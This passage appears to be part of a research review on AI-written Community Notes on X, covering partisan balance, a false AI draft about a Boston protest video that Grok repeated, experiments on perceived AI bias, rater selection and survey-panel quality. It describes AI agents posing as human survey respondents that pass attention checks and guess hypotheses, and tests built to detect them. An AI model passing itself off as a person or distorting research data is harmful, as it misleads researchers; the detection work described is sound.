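| Without a note | −0.095 |

The requests were split almost evenly between the parties, but note writers corrected Republicans slightly more often. After adjusting for other features of the post and its author, Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of getting a note were about 11% higher for the most Republican authors than for the most Democratic ones. One of those features was how much the author followed public figures with a record of false statements. This probably overlaps with party, so the adjustment may hide part of the difference.

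If AI writers drew evenly from such requests, their notes might be more balanced between the parties than the 60–40 split Renault and colleagues found, though not necessarily fairer.

The present lists also differ from the requests in that study. They include posts on which someone has merely asked Grok whether a claim is true, and no one has reported the party balance of those posts. When X builds the lists for AI writers, it also gives more weight to requests from users whose earlier requests often led to visible notes.

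This could preserve an old imbalance. If most past successes were corrections of Republicans, the users who requested them gain influence. The Notable Post Model, which chooses posts for X's own note writer, could have a similar effect, since X trained it on the same past successes. That training helps the model find posts that need correcting if the old imbalance reflected a real difference in what the parties post, but if the imbalance came from biased selection, the model would repeat the bias even without party labels.

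The largest list also omitted some posts that people had successfully corrected. It contained 73.4% of the posts on which a person had written a successful note, and the Notable Post Model's selection from it contained 55.8% of them. An operator with access to the lists could estimate each poster's party and compare the partisan balance among posts that were flagged, selected, given a draft note and finally corrected. If the flagged posts were evenly split but 80% of the submitted notes corrected Republicans, the imbalance would have arisen inside the AI writer. Fact-checkers would still have to examine a random sample of the posts the AI writer passed over, without knowing who posted them, to find out whether the imbalance was justified.

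### The posts one AI writer skipped

AI writers can only call a post misleading, so they can write no note when Hale's critics attack an accurate one. Li and Bakker told their AI writer to write no note whenever it was unsure, and it skipped more than a third of the posts it retrieved. They then checked whether anyone else had written notes on those posts.

| | Judged not to need a note | Too little evidence |
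|---|---|---|
| Share of all retrieved posts | 29.0% | 6.9% |
| A person proposed a note | 38.6% | 45.1% |
| X showed a person's note as helpful | 7.8% | 12.2% |
| Another AI writer proposed a note | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| X showed another AI writer's note as helpful | 2.0% | 2.2% |

A visible note by a person is the best sign that the AI writer was wrong to skip a post, because raters across viewpoints agreed that the note was helpful. By that measure, the AI writer wrongly skipped about one in thirteen of the posts it thought needed no note and one in eight of those for which it found too little evidence. These wrongly skipped posts make up about 3% of all the posts it considered. The true figure may be higher, since many good notes never collect enough ratings to become visible. A proposed note alone proves little, because some people may have written one to say that the post was *not* misleading,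 which would agree with the AI writer.

Among posts where the AI writer had too little evidence, people wrote notes on 94% of those about sports and 73% of those about AI-generated content, which suggests that evidence existed but the AI writer couldn't find or use it. People wrote notes on only 33% of those about politics and elections. They may have found these claims just as hard to settle as the AI writer did, or they may have expected that raters would never agree.

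Many of the posts that the AI writer judged not to need a note were also about politics, social issues or international conflicts. Li and Bakker do not report whose posts these were, so it is unclear whether skipping them favoured a party. Politics and elections made up 21% to 25% of the posts with notes, whether the notes came from the AI writer, from people or from both, but this share does not show how the posts were split between Republicans and Democrats.

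### "Note not needed"

Some raters thought that even this cautious AI writer corrected posts that didn't need a note. When people on X rate a note as not helpful or only somewhat helpful, they can choose "note not needed" as a reason. On posts that had both AI and human notes, they chose it in 36.6% of such ratings for Li and Bakker's AI notes and 25.7% for human notes. Raters also chose it more often for AI notes than for human notes in R Street Institute's data on all AI writers, which covered only "not helpful" ratings.

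These percentages could mislead, because AI notes attract fewer complaints about bias. If 100 people reject a note, 26 might do so because it isn't needed and 28 others because it is biased. If a politer version wins over those 28, the share who say the note isn't needed rises to 26 of 72, or 36%, although no one has changed their mind about that. This effect can't fully explain Li and Bakker's data, however. Their AI notes drew roughly 4,100 complaints that a note wasn't needed and the human notes 4,200, even though the AI notes usually had far fewer ratings.

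Li and Bakker explain that the complaint often arose when their writer took a post too literally and corrected a joke, satire or a personal opinion. R Street Institute gives similar examples. One AI note correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Another gave the exact source of a viral clip that the poster had obviously shared as entertainment. Such notes can pass every check for accuracy and neutral wording.

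Literal reading may not explain all of the difference, though. The figures of 36.6% and 25.7% are for notes on the same posts, so a bad choice of post can't be the only cause. Most of the human notes on those posts had appeared first, and a rater who had already seen a good one might have thought the AI's note unnecessary. Some raters may also object to AI notes in general. When Li and Bakker pooled all the ratings, including those on posts where only the AI writer had written a note, the gap grew to 42.5% against 26.0%, as one would expect if the AI writer also chose some posts that needed no correction.

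"Note not needed" can also be a partisan complaint. A follower of the commentator who said that unemployment had doubled might choose it just because they share the commentator's politics. Neither study reports how often raters chose this reason by their own political leaning or by the party of the person who posted, so it is impossible to tell whether AI writers take one side's humour literally more often than the other's.

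Unnecessary notes take up volunteers' time even when raters stop them from being shown. R Street counted 277,282 ratings that marked an AI note as unnecessary, about 16% of all ratings of AI notes, and estimated that they took volunteers 6,900 hours. Better filters can help. One developer found that the first version of an early AI writer produced too many poor notes, and that it performed better after the developer added a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions. AI writers can also handle some posts involving humour. Among notes containing words related to satire or jokes, X showed 25.9% of the AI notes and 6.6% of the human ones. Many of these notes probably warned readers that a post was satire, which is easier than recognising when a joke needs no explanation.

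### A wrong draft about a protest video

On 18 October 2025, the news channel MSNBC showed aerial footage of a large crowd in Boston at a "No Kings" rally, one of many protests against President Trump that day. According to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025), an AI note writer drafted a note on a post with the clip, saying that the video came from a 2017 protest in Boston and not from the rally, "which was indeed a large event".

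The footage was from the rally. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025) report in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017* that four television stations in the Boston area and one in New Hampshire had broadcast similar views that day. According to a BBC Verify report quoted by The Alaska Current (2025), none of the draft's three links about protests in 2017 supported its claim about the footage.

Raters never approved the note, and X labelled it "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". But contributors have to see a draft to rate it, and some took screenshots. Pro-Trump influencers shared these as evidence that protesters had exaggerated their numbers, and Grok repeated the false date in answers to users. On 19 October, Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote that Democrats were "dishonestly sending around a video from 2017", in a post he later deleted.

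The prolific AI account Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote the draft. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that the account eventually submitted a correction with a screenshot of its own mistake. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, could not remember an earlier case of a note spreading a false claim before people had finished rating it.

The draft was mildly worded and even conceded the protesters' main point, that the rally was large. But it still gave one party a false accusation to use against the other, with the apparent authority of a fact-check. Human approval kept the note from appearing under the post but could not stop the claim from spreading. A check before submission might have stopped it. For example, the Screenshot Rejector in X's own note writer would probably have rejected the draft because its three links didn't support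 its claim.

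## What happens when readers are told the AI is biased

The false draft about the protest video gave people a real reason to distrust AI note writers. But readers can also lose confidence in a model that has made no mistake if they are told it favours the other party. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) measured how much such a warning reduces a model's ability to persuade.

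### One model, four introductions

In December 2025 and January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. One was that tax cuts pay for themselves, as Governor Hale's ally claims in the earlier example. Each respondent discussed one of these misconceptions with ChatGPT, which replied three times. The researchers used the same prompt for everyone, telling the model to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their main hypothesis before collecting the data.

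The conditions differed only in what respondents saw before the conversation:

| Condition | What respondents saw first | Persuasion lost, compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A waiting screen | – |
| General caution | A message that developers try to reduce bias but no AI is perfectly neutral | 0.03 points (could be chance) |
| Light warning | A message that ChatGPT's training data lean towards the other party | 0.27 points |
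| Strong warning | A similar message, plus facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party | 0.34 points |

In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strong warning it fell by only 0.86 points, a 28% loss of persuasion (error range 16% to 40%). The light warning reduced persuasion by 23%, so the details about Altman may have added little. In the control group, 34.4% of people completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning. The general caution made almost no difference, so respondents apparently minded an imperfect AI much less than one that sided with their opponents.

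DiGiuseppe and Robison used true statements about Altman in both versions of the strong warning. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party. The same company could look like an opponent to either side. The claims about training data had weaker support, and the researchers told respondents afterwards that research on the direction of such biases was inconclusive.

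Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Both warnings raised this suspicion among both groups, and the gap between the parties was no longer statistically significant. ChatGPT lost somewhat more of its persuasive effect among Democrats, but that difference could easily be due to chance. General trust in chatbots fell by only a tenth of a standard deviation after the strong warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that figure for all participants combined, so it doesn't show whether one party lost more trust than the other.

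They also looked for people who might be immune to the warnings, and found none. The effect did not clearly depend on:

- whether the misconception matched the respondent's party line
- how strong a partisan the respondent was
- how much the respondent disliked the other party
- how much the respondent had trusted AI beforehand
- how much the respondent claimed to know about the topic

These comparisons split the sample into smaller groups, so they could have missed modest differences.

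The transcripts suggest that the warnings may have worked by leading people to treat the conversation as a contest with the model. People who had read the strong warning wrote and argued more, but showed little sign of dismissing the model's arguments.

This limits what any prompt constraint can achieve, because a constraint changes the note's text and the warnings were about its source. If the commentator tells followers that the AI behind the Hale note learned its politics from liberal newspapers, the note may look more slanted to them, even though neither its wording nor the model's instructions have changed. The operator could rewrite the prompt, but the new note would still come from an AI with the same reputation.

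Even after the strong warning, respondents still moved 72% as far as the control group did. The conversations also diverged once people started arguing, because ChatGPT responded to their arguments. A fact-check note can't respond to a suspicious reader, so a warning might reduce its persuasive effect by more or less than 28%.

### Two audiences, one broadcast

Readers can also see bias without being warned about it. In the hostile media effect, people on opposite sides of a dispute each think the same report is slanted against them. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) established the effect using news coverage of a massacre in September 1982, in which militiamen killed civilians in two Beirut refugee camps. People disagreed bitterly about how much responsibility Israel bore.

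The researchers showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of American television news about the massacre. The students rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. The average rating was 2.9 among pro-Israeli students, 6.7 among pro-Arab students, and 3.8 among students with mixed or neutral feelings.

The two groups disagreed partly about what the broadcasts contained. Pro-Arab students thought 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16% and 57%. But when Vallone and colleagues adjusted for these differences, the groups still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair. People who are sure the facts favour their side will think a report giving both sides equal weight distorts the truth. On both sides, the students who considered themselves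 best informed saw the most bias.

The plain note about unemployment under Hale could provoke the same reaction. The governor's supporters might want it to mention rising unemployment in neighbouring states, while opponents might want it to mention people who have stopped looking for work. Each group could see the omission as slant. Instructing the model to use neutral wording would satisfy neither group, because they disagree about which facts a fair note should include.

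The hostile media effect does not always appear. Shortly before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues surveyed 160 voters, and 66% thought the media had been fair. After the election, they asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate specific articles. The supporters did not generally see hostile bias, apparently because few still cared much. Notes on heated disputes are therefore at greater risk of seeming biased than notes on uncontroversial subjects, such as mislabelled animal videos.

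The students also inferred that the programmes' editors personally opposed their side. So a text that looks slanted can damage its source's reputation, just as distrust of a source can make its text look slanted.

### How much a rewrite can do

Rewriting a text would not reduce perceived bias if that bias came entirely from readers' loyalties. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether rewriting helps, using ten opinion headlines from the liberal news channel MSNBC. In their first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". The 176 Republicans in the analysis rated the edited headlines as no less biased and no more trustworthy than the originals. A separate group who saw both versions side by side noticed a small difference, but readers of a published note see only one version.

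In the second experiment, the researchers let the model reframe each headline in a style that conservatives might find fair. For example, a policy described as "a license to discriminate" became one "viewed as permitting discrimination". This time conservatives saw less bias, by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.37 points. Liberals' trust also rose slightly. The reframing worked about equally well for strong and weak partisans.

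Wording therefore affects perceived slant, but the method that worked would be risky in a fact-check note. The phrase "viewed as" turns a statement into a report of someone's opinion. That may suit a headline on an opinion column, but writing in a note that the commentator's claim "is viewed as inaccurate" removes the assertion that unemployment has not doubled. Another group of conservatives compared the original and reframed headlines, and in 38.1% of their judgments they said that a factual claim had changed.

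Feroz and Kunst also used language models to simulate the participants, based on each real person's age, gender, race and attitudes. In the first experiment, all six models predicted that the milder words would reduce perceived bias and raise trust, but this did not happen with people. An operator who tested prompts on such simulated readers could easily adopt an instruction whose effect real readers don't notice.

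### An AI, or Elon Musk's AI

Labeling a message as AI-generated seems to do little to reduce its persuasiveness as long as readers don't connect the AI with a party. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* found that the label made no clear difference for messages about public policy. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points. Crediting the messages to a human expert made no difference either.

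Crediting a fact-check to an AI may even help with some readers. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (Hegemann, 2025), 1,450 Republicans saw invented social media posts that endorsed real statements by Trump, most of them false. Some posts had a fact-check label credited to an AI, to independent fact-checkers or to Community Notes. The labels together reduced engagement with misleading posts by only 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. The AI label reduced engagement most reliably, while the fact-checkers' label had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may regard AI as less biased than the alternatives, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

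Other results are less encouraging. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, found substantial resistance to news attributed to AI when people chose what to read, and doubt that such attribution will lead people to more diverse viewpoints. The Institute for Public Relations summarises an experiment in which 645 Americans read corrections credited to experts, an AI, a crowd, or experts working with an AI. Members of both parties found a correction less credible when it cleared the other party of a false charge. A Republican reading the Hale note is in that position, however the note is labelled.

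He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built two fact-checking chatbots from GPT-5.1. They prompted one to reflect a left-leaning ideology and the other a right-leaning one, and let each search only fact-checking sites and news outlets on its own side. The 705 participants saw examples of the outlets, such as Mother Jones or Breitbart, and most recognised the chatbots' leanings. They rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5 before and after consulting a chatbot.

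When a chatbot correctly called a headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about 0.8 points, and the chatbot's perceived politics made no clear difference. Its perceived politics mattered only for true headlines that were far from the participant's own politics. Trust in these headlines rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant from the participant.

This result is compatible with DiGiuseppe and Robison's, though it looks more optimistic. He and colleagues showed participants where the chatbots got their information but didn't warn them that the AI might be working against their side. Participants were also judging headlines rather than defending beliefs they had already declared. In both experiments, people often accepted corrections from an AI they thought was on the other side. But in a second group, where participants could choose their chatbot, 88.8%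 of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

People make similar choices on X. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed 1.67 million fact-check requests that users sent to Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. On posts that both chatbots checked, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false 13.6% of the time. Users who choose an AI for its politics may therefore get different answers about whether a claim is true.

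Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from the chatbots improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a check when they knew it came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. This is the closest evidence on whether the politics of an AI's owner affect belief, though the experiment can't separate the effect of Grok's reputation from that of its owner, Elon Musk.

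Grok's reputation does not match its answers very well. In Hall's later round of ratings, Americans saw more left slant in Grok than in any other major model. Brookings found that Grok had shifted to the right on the Political Compass, but a Pew Research Center quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal". In July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk publicly called this an "idiotic response", and the next day a new version named low fertility rates instead. Anyone who followed that exchange learned something about Musk's politics, and would not easily forget it when reading a neutral note from Grok.

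Political leaders shape these reputations too. In July 2025, Trump issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". According to Brookings, the order counts concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as ideological. The order may change how companies train their models, but its title also implies to the public that existing AI is left-wing. Democrats, meanwhile, have criticised technology executives for courting Trump. No one has measured how these messages affect readers of AI-written notes. Many readers may be open to influence, since most of DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group did not yet have strong opinions about the political bias of language models.

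### Does trust come from the people who rate the notes?

Li and colleagues offered an answer to this problem before most of these experiments appeared. They argue that trust in Community Notes comes "not from who drafts the notes, but from who evaluates them". On this view, a Democrat doesn't have to trust Grok, because people who usually disagree must approve its note before the public sees it.

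DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment does not refute this, because their respondents dealt with ChatGPT alone and had no sign that people from both parties had approved its answers. On X, notes labelled as AI-written have also been rated well on average by left-, centre- and right-leaning raters. But raters have volunteered to judge notes on their merits, and ordinary readers may be quicker to dismiss a note because an AI wrote it.

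The argument assumes that readers know about the rating process and care more about it than about who wrote the note. Li and colleagues cite research by Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), which concluded that community notes increase trust in fact-checking. But at that time people both wrote and rated the notes, so the trust could have come from either role. Hegemann's experiment is harder to reconcile with the argument. If community approval were the main source of trust, the Community Notes label should have worked at least as reliably as the AI label, but its effect disappeared in some of the checks. However, Hegemann measured engagement, and a Republican could trust a note and still like the post above it.

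A direct test would give Democrats and Republicans the same note but vary what they are told about it. Some readers would learn that a person had drafted it, and others that Grok had. Half of each group would also learn that people who usually disagree with each other had rated it helpful. If Li and colleagues are right, Democrats and Republicans should differ much less in how they react to Grok's name when they know about those ratings.

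Approval also means little unless raters catch the errors that suspicious readers worry about, and Li and colleagues warn that persuasive but inaccurate notes could get past them. Chatbots easily misled participants in He and colleagues' study. When one wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about a full point, even though participants could see the chatbot's sources and question it for as long as they liked. Raters on X may be more careful than paid survey participants, but they face the same kind of confident, well-sourced text. To help them, Li and colleagues propose having one AI attack a note and another defend it, with the rater as judge. That could expose a misread table, but raters might distrust those two AIs as well.

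The argument also depends on a large and active community, which is already under strain. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated how Community Notes would have developed if X had not let users ask Grok questions. In the three months after Grok's introduction, requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below that estimate. The estimate uses only three months of earlier data, and the study concerns the chatbot, not AI note writers. Still, if people stop rating notes because they can ask Grok directly, the legitimacy of a growing number of AI-written notes will depend on the raters who remain. Li and colleagues similarly warn that human contributors may lose interest or face more notes than they can rate.

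Finally, readers must trust the raters more than the AI, but critics can accuse the raters of bias too. A commentator who dislikes the Hale note could claim that left-wing activists control the ratings, or tell Democrats that Musk's admirers do. Li and colleagues want platforms to verify that each rating account belongs to a different person and to limit coordinated groups. Those measures would make the accusation less likely to be true, but they would help readers accept the notes only if readers heard about them and believed the platform. On X, that means believing a company that also writes many of the notes.

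## What a panel of raters can and cannot show

Nearly all the evidence about whether notes seem partisan comes from panels of raters, who are either volunteers on Community Notes or people paid to take a survey. Volunteers choose which notes to rate. Paid respondents rate whatever they are given, but they may differ from the public, guess what the researchers hope to find, or let a chatbot answer for them.

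### Volunteers choose what they rate

X publishes every rating but almost nothing about the raters. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that half of all raters had judged 29 notes or fewer by March 2025, but some rated far more, which raised the average to 117.5. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that the most active contributors are selective about what they engage with and substantially more polarised than contributors overall.

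Letting contributors choose which notes to rate can distort the result even if everyone rates honestly. Suppose 1,000 contributors see the plain note about unemployment under Governor Hale, and 900 mildly approve of it while 100 strongly dislike it. If 5% of those who approve rate the note, and 40% of those who dislike it do, the note gets 45 good ratings and 40 bad ones. It looks controversial, although 90% of the people who saw it approved. X's algorithm can't fully correct for this, because it has no record of the people who saw the note but didn't rate it.

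X collects some ratings that partly avoid this problem. Laprevotte explains that X occasionally shows contributors notes at random and marks the resulting ratings as "population-sampled" in its public data. These raters did not seek out the subject, though they did choose to join the programme. Such ratings are also scarce, and in one of Laprevotte's comparisons only 635 of 11,498 notes had the minimum of three.

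### One number for a person's politics

X developed its algorithm in the United States, where a single left–right scale describes politics fairly well. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether the rater and note factors also capture the main political divide elsewhere. They estimated the politics of X accounts in 13 countries from the members of parliament each account followed, then checked whether a post author's politics predicted the sign of the note factor for notes on that post.

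In the United States, a note's factor usually matched the left–right position of the person who wrote the post. When two posts had notes with factors of opposite sign, the posters' left–right positions put them in the right order 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across all 13 countries, positions on each country's main political divide did so 81% of the time on average, from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In Japan and Brazil, the factor also reflected people's attitudes to elites and institutions. A single factor is therefore a reasonably good measure of political disagreement.

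A more serious limitation is that raters seldom agree across the political divide on the subjects that define it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes shown as helpful | All notes shown as helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
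| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Notes about scams, fraud and impersonation did much better, at 39%. These figures can't show whether the election notes were as accurate as the others, since people may write worse notes when an election is at stake. But *The trust consensus paradox*, a report by ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, found that accurate, well-sourced notes on politically charged events frequently went unpublished. Disagreement among raters is therefore weak evidence that a note is slanted. Because the notes X shows are disproportionately about easier subjects, a study of only those notes will make AI note writers look more acceptable to both parties than they are on the hardest topics.

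### When people can see each other's party

Contributors to Community Notes use aliases. In *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people know each other's politics. In the summer of 2023, they asked 432 Democrats and Republicans to write notes on political posts, first alone and then with a partner over chat. Only some partners could see each other's party. Experts and a separate group of 1,610 Democrats and Republicans rated the notes from 0 to 10.

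The experts found the joint notes more helpful than the individual ones. But the experts and the raters from both parties saw a smaller improvement when partners knew each other's party. Some of these pairs wrote a worse note together than alone. Mixed pairs improved their notes more than all-Republican pairs did on posts from Republican accounts, while the make-up of the pair made no clear difference on Democrats' posts.

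Everyone wrote alone first, so some of the general improvement may have come from having a second try. That can't explain the effect of the party labels, because pairs with and without labels followed the same order. The labels affected the writers, but the experiment did not test whether similar signals change how people rate a finished note. Researchers would still be wise to hide the writer's identity and politics from a panel, unless they want to measure the effect of that information.

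### Good notes that never appear

Nobody knows how helpful a real note truly is, so nobody can count the helpful notes that X fails to show. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* avoids this problem by using simulations. Truong and colleagues gave each simulated note a true helpfulness and a political lean, generated ratings from simulated people, and ran those ratings through X's published algorithm.

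Truong and colleagues first simulated 2,000 raters who each judged all 2,000 notes, and the algorithm hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes. They then simulated 20,000 notes with ratings spread as unevenly as they are on X. Even without any polarisation, 30–40% of the helpful notes stayed hidden. That share rose above 40% when raters were honest but biased, and above 80% when they differed widely in how generous they were. When the notes themselves were strongly polarised, almost 80% of those the algorithm published were not truly helpful.

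Both errors increased when people mainly rated notes from their own side and decreased when they rated notes from the other side. This is a reason to assign notes to panel members instead of letting them choose.

The percentages depend on some simplifications. A simulated note counts as helpful if its true score is above 0.40, so hiding a note that deserves 0.41 counts as a full error. The simulated raters follow the same equation that the algorithm uses, which real people do not. Note quality also varied more in one simulation than in the other, so missing ratings may not explain the whole increase from 1.3%.

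Truong and colleagues also simulated people who deliberately misrate good notes, and found that a small minority could keep those notes from appearing. Organised voting happens in practice too. Besides the campaign against the Jacqueline Kennedy note, Columbia Journalism Review found at least twenty other appeals to followers to vote notes down. A sudden drop in a note's ratings can therefore reflect a campaign rather than the views of ordinary raters.

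### Publishing notes by precedent

In November 2026, Laprevotte proposed a way to publish some of the hidden notes. X's formula penalizes a note for having too few ratings. The proposed rule is instead based on whether X has already published notes with weaker support.

The rule describes each note with eight numbers, four for each political side:

- how strongly raters on that side supported the note
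- how strongly they opposed it
- how many of them rated it
- how many of them were far from the political centre

To qualify, a note must do at least as well on all eight numbers as at least five notes that X has already shown. No rejected note may match or beat it on all eight, and its total support must reach a minimum. It must still qualify with one imaginary, strongly negative rating added, which prevents a single vote from deciding a close case.

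Suppose five old notes were published with little support on the right and some opposition on the left. If the Hale note has more support and less opposition on both sides, and at least as many raters of each kind, the rule would publish it. The old notes could be about football or vaccines, because the rule compares only ratings.

Laprevotte applied the rule to 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It would have published 75.4% of the notes that X showed, usually a little earlier, along with 35,945 that X did not show. Among population-sampled raters, 85.8% of the ratings of these extra notes were favourable, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X published and 92.0% for those that both published. (These shares leave out "somewhat helpful" ratings.)

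The extra notes had a median of 50 ratings, so the rule mainly helps notes that have attracted some attention and can do little for a note that only three people have rated. It also reduces reliability, since about a third of the extra notes it approved before X froze their status no longer qualified on the later evidence. Laprevotte suggests checking such notes again as ratings come in. The rule would make it harder to suppress notes deliberately but easier to promote them.

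Relying on precedent also carries over any flaws in past judgments. If raters have often approved calm, well-written notes without checking the figures, there will be many precedents for approving the false note that says unemployment fell to 3.6%.

### Paid respondents

A researcher who pays for a panel can choose who rates each note. This removes the problem of self-selected subjects but creates other problems.

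Participants may guess what a study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. If someone reads a taunting note next to a polite one and has to say which is more biased, the purpose of the study is obvious. It is safer to show the two versions to different people, mix in notes on other subjects, and ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing.

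The wording of the question also matters. "How biased is this note?" suggests that the note is biased, while "How fair is this note?" suggests that it is fair. If raters can answer only "biased" or "not biased", their answers don't show which party they think the note favours. If 30% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans call the Hale note biased, they may agree about a fault in its wording, or each group may think the note favours the other (the hostile media effect). It is better to ask raters whether the note favours Democrats, Republicans or neither, with the parties listed in random order.

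The participants also may not resemble the public. Many studies recruit through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, gave the same survey about AI to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 from a sample matched more closely to the census. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific participants were more liberal and more highly educated, and 64% had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% of the other sample.

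Recruiting equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans would not necessarily solve this. Pauketat and colleagues found that age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the differences between the samples, so they doubt that adjusting for such characteristics would make Prolific results representative. Republicans who take paid online surveys may also be unusually comfortable with AI, and therefore more willing to accept notes it wrote. The Pauketat survey covered AI's moral status and risks, not fact-checks, so it can't show how large that effect would be.

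### Answers that no person gave

Some paid respondents may be AI programs. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that takes surveys while posing as a person with a particular age, education and party. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless participants and simple bots.

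The program also produced demand effects. In a copy of a well-known experiment on whether Americans would support attacking a democracy, it guessed the hypothesis in more than 84% of trials, and its answers produced an effect 22.2 percentage points larger than the original experiment found among people. Careless participants usually make a real effect harder to detect, but a program like this could make an effect appear where none exists.

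How much this matters depends on how many such programs take part. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests that almost all people pass, such as checks for whether a respondent types unnaturally or follows instructions in invisible text. On Prolific, 6.0% of respondents failed at least one test, compared with 41.0% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and between 8.6% and 19.6% on the other five platforms. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed.

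Suppose a neutrality instruction has no effect on real readers, but AI respondents guess that the researchers expect one and their answers shift by 22 points, as in Westwood's experiment. If AI respondents make up 6% of the panel, the measured effect will be about 1.3 points (0.06 × 22). If they make up 41%, it will be about 9 points, which is larger than many of the real differences in this field. Both figures are rough, since they assume that everyone who failed a test was an AI, and some were probably people who pasted text or looked up answers.

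Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood showed only that a program can complete a survey once someone gives it a link. They say the program would also have to build up an account history on a platform and avoid detection over many surveys. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another has advised it, but results from Zhang and colleagues partly support their objection. In that study, the tests caught every agent that outside experts had built without knowing what the tests were. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Losing money on each survey would deter someone seeking a profit, but perhaps not someone who wanted to influence the result.

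Real people who get help from a chatbot may be a more common problem. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that found they were not yet doing so. It also quotes an outside researcher who considers coordinated human fraud part of a broader problem. If a participant pastes the Hale note into a chatbot and asks whether it is biased, the panel records the chatbot's opinion. That opinion would be a poor substitute for the human judgment the panel was paid to provide, since models predicted people's perceptions of bias poorly in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall.

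### How many ratings a comparison needs

Even a panel of honest, attentive people may be too small. Suppose 50% of readers call the notes from one prompt biased, and 45% say this of the notes from another. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (known as 80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. The number of ratings needed for each prompt is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

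The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The second bracket measures how much yes-or-no answers vary, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Detecting a difference half that size, 2.5 points, would require about four times as many ratings.

This formula assumes that every rating is independent, as if 1,560 different people each rated one note. In practice, people rate several notes, and someone who sees bias everywhere will see it in most of them. The standard correction multiplies the number of ratings by:

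1 + (ratings per person − 1) × correlation between one person's ratings

Li and Bakker's estimates from X imply a correlation of about 0.16. If each person rates 18 notes, as in the study of 10,007 Americans, the multiplier is about 3.8. Each prompt then needs about 5,900 ratings from about 330 people. Asking people to rate more notes saves on recruitment, but each additional rating adds less information. (If everyone rates notes from both prompts, the comparison needs fewer ratings, because a suspicious person marks down both.)

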